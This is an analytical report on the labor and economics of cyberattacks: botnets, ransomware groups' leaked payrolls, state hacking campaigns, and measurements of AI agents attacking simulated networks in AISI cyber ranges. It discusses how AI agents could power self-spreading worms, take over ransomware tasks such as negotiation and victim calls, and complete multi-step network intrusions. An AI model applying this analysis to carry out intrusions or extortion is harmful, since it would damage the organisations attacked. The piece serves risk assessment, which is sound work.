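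Fast scanning makes less popular software worth attacking. Among 20,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that scans as fast as Slammer doubles its infections every 37 seconds and reaches half the machines in about nine minutes. At Code Red's scanning rate, reaching half would take about a week. The effect of speed adds to Zhuo and colleagues' argument that obscurity will protect software less as exploits become cheaper.

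A worm or botnet usually provides only shallow access. An attacker can rent out a hijacked camera's internet connection or use it in a DDoS attack, but the camera seldom holds anything worth stealing. Most of the programs that criminals loaded onto XCPE's boxes resold the owners' connections or faked views of advertisements. Botnets sometimes reach more valuable networks, though. Krebs on Security reported in January 2026 that Kimwolf was present in company and government networks and could scan the devices around it. Going further into such a network requires decisions that the botnet's program cannot make.

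### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of a botnet's size can differ by a factor of ten. PC Gamer points out that the security company HUMAN counted more than 1 million devices in BadBox 2.0, while Google counted more than 10 million. Estimates for Kimwolf are closer together, ranging from at least 1.8 million in Tom's Guide's *Nearly 2 million Android devices hijacked by massive new botnet* to more than 2 million a few months later, and part of that difference may be real growth. For XCPE, the security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices over four months, somewhat above Google's figure. The founder of a company that took part in the takedown called 1.3 million "highly conservative".

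The main difficulty in counting infected devices is that one device can appear under many addresses, because internet providers often give a customer a new one. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai's scans from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. To avoid counting a device repeatedly, they counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. Turnover also explains part of the difference, since restarting a device removed Mirai and the botnet had to infect it again.

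Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected devices. Moore and colleagues saw Slammer's traffic from 74,856 addresses, but errors in the worm's random number generator meant that many copies never scanned the parts of the internet the researchers were monitoring. Several infected devices on a home network can also share one public address and be counted as one. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it "extremely challenging" to estimate the size of proxy networks.

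Whether BadBox 2.0 had one million or ten million devices makes little difference for judging resources, because its operators did not have to pay for each device.

### What AI could add to a worm

A worm with an AI agent, unlike an ordinary worm, could examine each machine, try several ways in, and use any passwords or connections it found there. More machines would be vulnerable to it, and a single patch would no longer stop it. It could also move deeper into a company's network without waiting for a person to decide what to do next.

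Such a worm could be dangerous even if each copy worked slowly. Suppose each copy took an hour to break into one new machine and always succeeded. K would be one per hour and the number of copies would double every 42 minutes, almost as fast as Code Red. Starting from one machine, the worm would reach a million in about 14 hours, if there were that many suitable targets. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the number of copies would double every seven hours and reaching a million would take almost six days, which would give defenders time to react.

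The agent needs a model, though, so the worm has to either carry one or call one over the internet. Files for capable models run to many gigabytes. An average Slammer copy sent about 1.6 megabytes per second, and at that rate a 10-gigabyte file would take nearly two hours to copy. Each infected device would also need hardware that could run the model. Cameras, routers and cheap TV boxes, which made up the largest botnets, do not have it, so a worm that carried its own model would be limited to a much smaller number of powerful computers.

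A worm that called an AI model running elsewhere could stay small and run on almost any device. But each attempt would cost money, and all the copies would depend on a service that someone could shut down. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, $10 per attempt and one success in 50, infecting a million machines would cost $500 million, or $500 each. Few criminals would pay that much to control a TV box, and an ordinary worm can infect the same machines for almost nothing.

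Using AI before the worm's release avoids both problems. An attacker could have a model find flaws and write exploits, then put several of them into a conventional worm that contains no AI. If the extra exploits doubled the number of vulnerable machines, the worm would at first spread twice as fast. Nimda, an early worm with several methods of spreading, used at least five in 2001, according to Staniford and colleagues. The main obstacle is that exploits that work across the internet, without an account on the target, are harder to produce, as Claude Mythos Preview's failure to build one for Linux suggests.

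An attacker could also wait until a conventional worm or botnet had spread and then use AI only on the most valuable machines. If 1% of a million infected devices were inside company networks, one $10 attempt on each of those 10,000 would cost $100,000. The botnet would supply the initial access almost for free, and the AI would then do the work that has so far needed people.

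## The labor behind ransomware

Ransomware groups such as Conti have carried out attacks by hand for years, breaking into one organization at a time, working out what it can afford and negotiating the ransom. The WannaCry worm, by contrast, locked machines without anyone choosing its victims. Leaked internal records from three of the largest ransomware groups make it possible to estimate how many hours of work each victim takes.

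### How groups divide the work

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes operators from affiliates. Operators write the ransomware, run the servers and the website that publishes stolen data, and usually process the payments. They mostly draw salaries. Affiliates earn a commission for breaking into networks, installing the ransomware and negotiating. Under this arrangement, known as ransomware as a service, affiliates rent the software by giving the operators a share of each ransom, and the operators spread the fixed cost of development over many affiliates' victims. Conti's operators most often kept 20% of a ransom, with a range of 5% to 40%.

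Other specialists support these two. Initial access brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into, launderers turn cryptocurrency into spendable money, and managers hire and pay the staff. Affiliates can change groups for a better commission or different software, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024). *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a victim of the group RansomHub that was puzzled to find itself negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate had switched groups and taken the stolen data along.

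Criminals who share money also need a way to stop each other from cheating. LockBit let its affiliates collect the ransom themselves, but only its administrator could unlock the victim's files, and did so after the affiliate had passed on 20% of the ransom. Gray, Manatova and colleagues found in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* that victims often waited hours, sometimes until the next day, for the administrator to unlock a few files as a test.

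### Conti's payroll

A Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's chats in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The main set contains about 168,000 messages from June 2020 to February 2022, with gaps when law enforcement disrupted the group. Conti negotiated with victims mainly through a separate portal, so the chats contain much more information about wages than about ransoms.

On July 18, 2021, a Conti manager called Mango counted 62 employees, and less than two weeks later the payroll had grown to 87, according to Krebs on Security (2022). In another message, Mango budgeted $146,294 a month for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. These employees were only part of the organization. Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* describes a team of 62 as one of five or six, which would mean 310 to 372 people in total if the other teams were the same size. It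 also cites an estimate of $6 million a year in overhead, enough to pay about 280 people $1,800 a month.

Most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week, in staggered shifts that kept someone on duty around the clock. Much of the work was monotonous. Testers had to check the group's programs against Microsoft's antivirus software about every four hours, because Microsoft updated it that often. Turnover was high, and in May 2021 Conti's leader wanted to hire 100 more people. The group advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and managers gave evasive answers to recruits who asked why the group paid them in cryptocurrency.

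Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million of Conti's expenses. Wages made up 70% to 88%, depending on how one counts payments that mixed wages with reimbursements. Servers were a minor cost. In March 2021, the fund for servers, domain names and software subscriptions ran short by $1,240. Krebs on Security reports that Conti repeatedly lost control of hijacked machines through simple oversights, such as forgetting to renew a domain name.

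The same study identified $77.9 million in ransoms, two and a half times the expenses. The margin was probably larger, since Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone. If Conti had kept only 20% of the $77.9 million, it could not have covered its expenses. Either the tracing missed most of the ransoms, or Conti's own staff carried out many of the attacks and the group kept the full ransoms from those attacks.

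### Black Basta and LockBit

Former Conti members formed the core of Black Basta, which appeared in April 2022. The group's leaked chats contain about 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, a period that covers roughly a third of the time it was active. The leak does not include conversations members held on other messaging services.

According to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025), the group's pay was very unequal. The negotiator, who also searched stolen files for financial records, probably earned a salary plus 1% of each ransom. A senior programmer who ran the servers received 10% of one ransom and about 15% of another. People who phoned victims to pressure them got $5 for each answered call, or $20 to $50 on a good day. Good tools could cost far more than such staff. Security Affairs reports that someone offered the group a private loader, a program that installs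 other malicious software, for $84,000 a month, as much as 46 Conti employees earned.

Black Basta also depended heavily on its leader, who wrote by far the most messages. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* describes the leader coordinating the others, developing new ways into networks, taking part in attacks and handling negotiations.

In May 2025, someone broke into a control panel that LockBit ran for its affiliates and published the database, which covers December 18, 2024 to April 29, 2025. The data is a poor guide to LockBit at its peak, because police had seized many of the group's servers in early 2024. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* reports that LockBit described this as only a "lite" panel, open to anyone who paid $777, and said its full panel was still running. Of the 75 users, 62 were labeled "newbie".

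These users attacked 118 confirmed victims, of which 18 paid a total of $2.46 million, including about $2.1 million from a single victim. Only ten users earned anything. In its more profitable years, LockBit had taken $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States alone, an average of $53,000 per attack, according to figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

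Gray, Manatova and colleagues conclude that the share of LockBit attacks leading to payment fell from 54% before the police operation to 11.5% afterwards. The 54% figure is probably much too high, because it divides 80 payments by only 148 attacks, while LockBit had listed 1,876 victims on its website. The share of affiliates who received any money, a safer comparison, fell from 41% to 13%.

### Hours of work per victim

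Group-IB's *The Conti Enterprise* counts 530 organizations whose data Conti published in 2021. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, which gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Employees | Victims in 2021 | Hours per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 1,060, if half of all victims paid and Conti never listed them | 117 |
| Middle | 87 | 530 | 328 |
| High | 372 | 530 | 1,404 |

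The number of unlisted victims is uncertain. Group-IB found 859 listed victims over about two years and believes the real total was significantly higher, but the US Department of Justice puts it at only "more than 900". Working hours are also uncertain, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Compromised 40 Firms in Just One Month* reports that Conti's members worked 14-hour days without holidays in one campaign.

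These estimates leave out affiliates who were not on the payroll, but LockBit's panel gives a rough upper limit on their work. If all 54 users who prepared a copy of the ransomware had worked full time for the 132 days the database covers, they would have spent about 345 hours per victim. Most were beginners and probably worked far less. Across all these estimates, an ordinary ransomware victim seems to take 100 to 1,750 hours of work, compared with Withers's rough minimum of 10,000 hours for a high-value target.

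Conti's average wage was about $11 an hour, so 328 hours of work cost about $3,600. Based on Chainalysis's figure, the group took in about $340,000 for each victim it listed in 2021. Replacing the whole payroll with free AI would have saved about 1% of that revenue under the middle estimate and less than 5% under the high one. The larger benefit would be that a group could attack more victims without recruiting, training and supervising more people.

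### Buying access

A group can save some of this labor by buying access to a network. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the company Darkweb IQ reported by The Record. The 2026 price is about a week's wages at Conti. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that is of limited use. The training institute SANS gives an average of $671 for 2025 and notes that sellers also offer "premium" access to large companies.

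Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in its latest annual report, equal to less than 2% of the ransoms it traced. At $671 each, this would buy about 21,000 ways into networks, yet ransomware groups claimed only 4,381 attacks in the first half of 2025. The gap suggests that getting into networks does not limit most groups, although some buyers want access for other crimes and some of the access they buy turns out to be useless.

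Skilled groups need only days to get from entry to encryption. In 2021, the security company Arete often saw them do it in under 48 hours. In a campaign late that year, Conti hit about 40 organizations in just over a month, and its fastest attack took three days. Among LockBit's less experienced affiliates, the median time between preparing the ransomware and the victim's first appearance in the group's records was 3.7 days, and the average was 11.8. These times are not quite comparable with the others, because an affiliate may prepare the ransomware before or after gaining entry.

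### Why ransoms and victim counts diverge

In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis estimates that victims paid $820 million in ransoms in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, while the number of attacks claimed by ransomware groups rose by 50%. The fall in payments may disappear, because Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more payments. It raised its 2024 estimate from $813 million to $892 million, as MEXC notes, and expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

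Total ransomware income is the number of victims multiplied by the share who pay and the average payment, so it can stagnate while attacks increase. The share who pay fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. If the number of victims rose by half, the number of payments fell by 31%, and the average payment must have risen by about a third for the total to fall only 8%. The median payment rose much more, from about $13,000 to nearly $60,000.

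The victim count is unreliable because most counts come from the groups' own websites, which mainly list victims who have not paid. Black Basta, for example, removed the names of victims who paid. If groups attacked 1,000 organizations and listed only those that refused to pay, they would list 370 if 63% paid and 710 if 29% paid. A fall in the payment rate can therefore nearly double the published count even when the number of attacks stays the same.

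The number of claimed ransomware attacks was still rising in 2026, though more slowly. Groups claimed 4,641 from January to June, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports a further 19% rise from June to July.

When fewer victims pay, each payment takes more work. At 328 hours per victim, a group needs about 520 hours per payment if 63% of victims pay, and about 1,130 hours if 29% do.

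Attackers can reduce the work by stealing data without encrypting it, which requires neither an encryption program nor a decryption tool. Attackers used encryption in 78% of the extortion cases that Unit 42 handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years (Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes groups that phone senior partners at American law firms and trick them into giving up the data on their own laptops. These attackers don't have to move through the firm's network, but they do need people, or perhaps AI models, to make convincing phone calls.

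### Tasks an AI agent could take over

| Task | What the leaks show | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing malicious programs | Much of Conti's low-paid staff did this | Most of it |
| Running servers and paying bills | Small sums, frequent lapses | Most of it, if a provider accepts the customer |
| Moving through networks | Affiliates usually kept about 80% of the ransom | A growing share |
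| Reading stolen files to set a price | One Black Basta negotiator did this for a salary and 1% | Nearly all of it |
| Phoning victims | $5 per answered call | Probably most of it, with a synthetic voice |
| Negotiating | About 21 messages per LockBit victim on average | Most of the writing, but the victim still has to trust the group |
| Sharing the money | Disputes, defections and leaks | Little, though a smaller group has fewer people to pay |
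| Laundering | Exchanges, mixing services and cash deliveries | The paperwork, but not the dependence on exchanges and couriers |

Negotiation looks fairly easy to automate. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit's affiliates followed a regular script of price talks, threats, deadlines and a free test of the unlocking tool. The affiliates also read victims' insurance contracts and bank statements to judge how much they could pay. An AI model can read such files far faster than a person and hold hundreds of conversations at once. Some negotiations are more demanding. Cisco Talos counted 4,423 messages across 208 LockBit chats, and a few chats ran to more than 300 messages, including technical support for files that would not unlock.

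CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, found that AI was mainly speeding up target research, phishing and coding. In leaked chats, Black Basta's members had already discussed using ChatGPT for phishing messages. CSIS expects mid-sized groups to gain the most, because they have enough skill to check AI output but have lacked the staff to work at scale. It also notes that two AI-assisted ransomware programs shared the same encryption flaws, which came from a criminal chatbot called WormGPT. Those flaws are weak evidence about the abilities of the best models, since Mythos Preview has written working exploits. Some criminals have also already used AI agents to carry out extortion.

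### Limits other than labor

One objection is that the real constraints on ransomware have always been getting paid, laundering the money and avoiding arrest, rather than labor. The stagnation in payments supports this view, as does LockBit's attempt to rebuild by opening its panel to almost anyone. Excluding the one large payment, its 118 victims paid an average of about $3,000 each, and adding recruits did not solve that problem.

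Conti's chats, on the other hand, show that the group could not keep enough capable programmers, testers and administrators. Mango complained that the group sometimes left victims waiting half a day for a reply. These failures cost the group money from organizations it had already broken into.

Laundering capacity does not seem scarce. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the year's ransoms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransomware groups are vulnerable because they rely on a few exchanges that police can reach, and AI agents would not change this. More than 90% of the identified payments to Conti came through the American exchange Gemini and one unidentified source, and Castaño and colleagues found that over a quarter of the LockBit ransoms they traced went straight to three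 exchanges.

AI systems could, however, make arrests and leaks less likely, because a group with fewer members has fewer people who could leak its files or inform on it. A disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials six months before the group's chats leaked. Black Basta's leader, detained in Armenia for two days in June 2024, suspected that someone had informed on them for a $10 million reward.

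If 29% of victims pay and each victim costs $3,600 in wages, the average ransom has to exceed $12,400 to cover those wages. If AI cut the labor cost to $360 per victim, an average ransom of about $1,240 would be enough. Many small businesses and clinics that are not worth a ransomware group's time today would become profitable targets, even if victims paid no more often than they do now.

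## The labor behind state campaigns

Conti's leaked chats revealed the group's wages, but no leak has exposed the payroll of a state hacking agency. Estimates of the labor behind state campaigns therefore rely on victims' reconstructions of the attacks, official headcounts, and the files of one Chinese contractor. Most state campaigns aim to spy or to keep access for a future crisis, and either can require years of work after the break-in.

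### SolarWinds

The best-documented case is the compromise of SolarWinds' Orion software, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, described the timeline in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). In October 2019 the hackers put harmless code into Orion as a test. They spent the next four to five months designing the malicious implant, which reached customers from March 2020. FireEye, itself a victim, found it that December.

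Those 14 months don't include the time the hackers spent choosing SolarWinds and breaking into it. Mandia guessed that they had started with a list of five to ten suppliers.

More than 17,000 organizations downloaded the implant, but the hackers continued the intrusion in only a few of them. Microsoft identified about 60 such victims, and the US government identified about 100, roughly 0.6% of the organizations that downloaded the implant. In each one, the hackers stole login credentials and then targeted particular people's emails and documents.

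The update gave the hackers access to thousands of networks with almost no extra work, but exploiting each one took human labor. A shortage of staff may have limited how many they exploited, but so may the risk of discovery, which rose with every additional victim. AI agents would have let them spy on many more organizations if labor was the limit, but would have helped much less if it was secrecy.

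The defenders' labor is easier to count than the attackers'. FireEye put almost 100 people on its investigation, who had to search 18,000 files in the Orion update to find the implant. Microsoft assigned 500 engineers, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

### The claim of 1,000 engineers

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing that at least 1,000 "very skilled, capable engineers" had worked on the campaign. Nine days earlier, he had said on television that the number was "certainly more than 1,000". Microsoft had analyzed the engineering steps it could see and estimated how many people those steps would have required. Smith did not give the senators a breakdown by task or a number of hours.

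The breached companies had a reason to make the attackers look formidable, because it is less embarrassing to be hacked by a huge team of engineers than by a small one. At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden objected to the impression that nothing could have stopped the hackers. The US Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the implant could not contact its controllers. Smith acknowledged that an organization following five standard precautions would probably have suffered almost no damage.

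George Kurtz, head of the rival security company CrowdStrike, testified that the hackers had exploited limitations in a Microsoft login system, using a technique documented in 2017. A former Microsoft employee, who now works for CrowdStrike, told ProPublica that Microsoft put its own interests ahead of its customers'. These accounts are a reason not to accept the estimate without a published calculation, though they don't show that it is wrong.

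Errata Security (2021), a blog by the creator of the internet scanner masscan, is the main critic of the figure and puts the real number at fewer than 100. It argues that reproducing software takes about ten times the effort of creating it, because the original programmers could build whatever suited them while imitators have to match it exactly. It adds that hackers try many things and follow up whatever works, and that a chain of lucky steps is hard to repeat on purpose.

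This correction only makes sense if Microsoft's engineers estimated how much labor they would need to copy the attack, but Smith described an estimate of how many people had taken part. The factor of ten is also a rule of thumb. If the hackers did try many things, the failed attempts took labor that Microsoft never saw, which would raise the number.

Even an accurate headcount would not be enough to estimate how much work the campaign took, because the total also depends on how long each person worked. A thousand engineers who each contributed one week would have worked 40,000 hours in total, while a hundred engineers working full time for 14 months would have worked about 233,000, almost six times as many.

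### Access that lasts for years

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that breaks into American energy, water, transport and communications organizations. US agencies warned in February 2024 that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a future conflict. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

The group mostly uses stolen passwords and the administration tools already on its victims' machines, so it has little malicious software to write or update. After the initial exploration, it seems to do upkeep only occasionally. At one victim, it copied password databases from three servers over four years, and at another it copied a password database twice in nine months.

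Nobody has published a credible estimate of Volt Typhoon's staff, but a hypothetical case gives a sense of scale. If each network needed one day of attention a month, keeping access to 100 networks for five years would take 48,000 hours of work, or about five full-time employees. AI agents that did this work would save a large state very little money. They would matter more if the state wanted to keep access to 10,000 networks, which would otherwise require nearly 500 people.

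Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telephone and internet companies to spy on their customers. The FBI said in August 2025 that the group had hit at least 200 American organizations and reached into 80 countries. Cisco Talos found that the hackers had kept their access to one network for more than three years.

Spying on a telephone company produces far more data than people can read. The hackers took call records in bulk but intercepted the conversations of far fewer people. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that criminals who stole gigabytes of files used to be unable to work out what they had, especially in a language they did not speak, and that AI has changed this. AI should help spies in the same way. Intelligence agencies have long employed linguists and analysts to do this work, so AI would extend a capacity they already have, while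 smaller states could gain one they have lacked.

### Military units and contractors

The US Cyber Mission Force, which carries out operations for US Cyber Command, reached its planned strength in 2018 with 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Sixty-eight of the teams protect the military's own networks, and the rest carry out or support operations against foreign hackers and other targets.

A cyber command's headcount is a poor measure of its ability. Smeets contrasts it with fighter jets, whose number and model give at least a rough idea of what an air force can do. Many members of Germany's large cyber command work in ordinary IT roles, and the Dutch command had never deployed independently by the time of the interview.

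China gives some of this work to private companies. In February 2024, internal files from one of them, i-Soon, were leaked. The leak contained more than 570 files, images and chat messages, including staff lists and contract books, according to the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed the files consider them genuine, and that the files indicate i-Soon broke into government systems in the United Kingdom and across Asia.

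US prosecutors, who charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025, say the company had more than 100 staff at times. It billed Chinese security agencies the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. One leaked record shows a price of about $55,000 for hacking Vietnam's economy ministry. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told DataBreachToday that this was not much for the time the job had probably taken. i-Soon's employees complained about their pay in the leaked chats. One researcher who reviewed the files put average after-tax pay outside management at 7,600 yuan a month, or roughly $1,000.

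At that wage, $55,000 would pay for at most 55 months of work, or about 9,200 hours. The actual number of hours must be much lower if the contract also covered taxes, managers, equipment and profit. It could still be well above the 100 to 1,750 hours that attacking an ordinary ransomware victim seems to take.

The contract price also leaves out some of what the state supplied. According to Value the Markets' *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company*, China's Ministry of Public Security, i-Soon's main customer, gave hacking companies proofs of concept (demonstrations that a software flaw is real). A contractor that receives these does not have to find every flaw itself.

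Because i-Soon's labor is so cheap, replacing its staff with AI would do more to increase the number of targets than to reduce the cost of each, as with Conti. An American or European agency that pays its engineers many times more would also save more per target.

### One operation and a standing organization

Published staffing figures count different things, and people often compare them as if they all described a single operation.

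| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 (Microsoft) | Engineers who worked on the whole SolarWinds campaign, for an unstated time |
| Fewer than 100 (Errata Security) | Skilled engineers involved in the actual hacks |
| About 6,200 (US Cyber Mission Force) | A permanent force, about half of it defensive |
| More than 100 (i-Soon) | A company serving many customers at once |

Suppose an agency's 500 employees work a total of one million hours a year and carry out 20 operations in that time. That averages 50,000 hours per operation. But if 20 people spend six months on each operation, the direct labor is only 20,000 hours. The other 30,000 hours go to training, shared tools, management and legal review.

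An agency that wants to run one more operation needs roughly 20,000 additional hours. A country starting from nothing has to build much of the organization before its first operation, so it needs more than 50,000 hours. Microsoft's and Errata Security's figures for SolarWinds could both be roughly right if the larger one includes people who built reusable tools and the smaller one counts only the core team.

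An AI agent that could do all 20,000 hours of direct work would let an established agency run many more operations. But a newcomer with the same agent would still lack anything the agent could not supply, such as intelligence about the targets.

### What a cyber force needs

Smeets's five requirements (people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure) help to identify what AI could replace.

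Human operators take a long time to train. Some countries have tried six-week courses, while others have concluded that training takes at least a year. Operators also lose skills they don't use. AI relaxes this constraint considerably, because an agency can run as many copies of a capable model as it can afford, and the copies don't need a year of training. AI can also take over much of the translation and analysis.

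Other jobs depend on authority or physical presence. Smeets writes that legal experts helped specify the notification plan and the authorization process when US Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 operation against Islamic State's use of the internet. An AI model could draft these documents, but a government bound by law would still want an official to take responsibility for approving them. Software also cannot replace a spy inside a building, like the Dutch mole who helped with Stuxnet.

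Smeets considers exploits perhaps the least important of the five, because most operations use flaws that are already public. He cites a 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, which estimated that the US government kept "probably dozens" of new zero-days a year, rather than hundreds. AI has made some of its clearest progress at finding and exploiting flaws, but for major states this may be one of their smaller problems. States without a stockpile of zero-days stand to gain more.

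Tools need constant testing as well as programming. The SolarWinds implant checked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down, and the hackers had to make that work without causing errors in Orion. Smeets said in the interview that if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, cyber commands with good testing facilities could operate at a scale that was then impossible. Claude Mythos Preview can write working exploits, which suggests that AI already matches a mid-level engineer at part of the job.

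AI would not necessarily reduce the cost of infrastructure. Smeets says that many European cyber ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing about a billion in one. AI could help to build simulated networks, but a realistic copy of a foreign network also requires intelligence about it, and sometimes the same physical equipment. AI could also help to fill databases of targets, such as the one that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, keeps of computers belonging to the engineers who run networks around the world.

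AI probably helps least with organizational structure. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, yet few carry out operations. Some may act only in wartime, which leaves their staff without real practice and makes it hard to keep good hackers. Militaries also prefer standard procedures, while hacking often depends on doing something unexpected. AI agents could reduce the need to recruit, but they could not change a command's legal mandate.

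### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that even a well-staffed organization faces a trade-off among speed, intensity and control, because improving one usually worsens the other two. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it reaches. Control covers both the hacked systems and the consequences of the operation.

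Hackers have to work in secret inside systems that other people designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. If they attack more machines, a victim is more likely to notice. Keeping an operation under tight control takes extra preparation and usually means accepting fewer targets or milder effects.

Maschmeyer tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The NotPetya worm took six months to develop and disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine, by one expert's estimate. It also spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. NotPetya's successor, BadRabbit, used much of the same code but did not spread automatically, and its creators made the damage reversible. BadRabbit took 12 months to develop and affected only about 200 targets.

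The comparison has two weaknesses. Maschmeyer dates the start of work on BadRabbit to September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya began, so the hackers cannot have spent all of the extra time correcting NotPetya's faults. The 31 months Maschmeyer gives for the second attack on Ukraine's power grid also include the 19 months leading up to the first, so they count time the group spent gaining earlier experience as time spent on the new operation.

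Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he doubts the usefulness of cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-off applies to any operation that relies on secret exploitation, and that such operations become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

The trade-off holds when everything else is equal, but AI changes how much a team can do in a given time. Agents could study an unfamiliar system faster, test an attack against more configurations, and check each victim before acting. This could make an operation faster without reducing the team's control over it. But running agents in thousands of networks would increase the risk of discovery, and one agent's mistake could expose the whole campaign.

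Some delays also have little to do with technical work. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command spends weeks or months on operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours, because it inherited an organization built for patient intelligence work. Faster agents would not remove the wait for approval unless commanders also delegated more decisions.

In the SolarWinds case, AI might have shortened the four to five months the hackers spent designing their implant. They would still have had to wait for SolarWinds to release an update and for customers to install it. The hackers spent most of the remaining time spying, which they had no reason to cut short.

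## What it costs an AI agent to break into a network

Ransomware affiliates usually keep about 80% of a ransom in return for breaking into a victim's network, moving through it and negotiating. Researchers have measured how well AI agents do the technical part of this work, and how much it costs, by running them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that states also use to train their hackers.

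In a range test, the testers give an agent a goal, such as copying a particular database, and a budget of tokens. The agent then runs commands on the simulated network without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The testers record how many steps of the attack it completed, how many tokens and hours it used, and what the tokens cost. They repeat the test, often ten times, because the same model can succeed in one run and get stuck early in the next.

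### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts on an ordinary machine inside the network, without any passwords, and has to complete 32 steps that end with the theft of an internal database. AISI built this route into the network on purpose. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps.

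Counting steps can make an agent look closer to the goal than it is. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps (69%), but those steps would have taken an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack (43%).

The same study found that progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular skill for this gain. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

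*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. That was about six steps more than it averaged with a tenth as many tokens. If that trend had continued, Opus 4.6 would have needed around 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, at about $32,000 per run. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that finishing the range by increasing the token budget alone would have been expensive.

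A better model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished The Last Ones for much less. In April 2026, AISI reported that it was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten. By July, four publicly released closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) had finished the range at least once, and the best had done so in seven of ten runs.

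### When a larger budget pays

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, too, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These longer runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

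A larger token budget per attempt can increase the number of tokens needed per success, because token use may rise faster than the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, the model would need 40 million tokens per success with the smaller budget and about 167 million with the larger one.

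In that case, an attacker who can fail without consequences would do better with many short attempts, unless the task is too long to finish in a short attempt. But if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, a sixfold increase in the chance of success may well be worth the extra tokens.

AISI and Irregular found that as the token budget for difficult tasks grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. Beyond a certain point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

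### Estimating the price of a run

The first widely quoted price for a run on The Last Ones was far too high. In April 2026 the writer Drew Breunig put it at $12,500 by multiplying the budget of 100 million tokens by Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million. Crosley points out that this treats every token as output. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because it keeps rereading the record of its own work, and input tokens cost less than output tokens.

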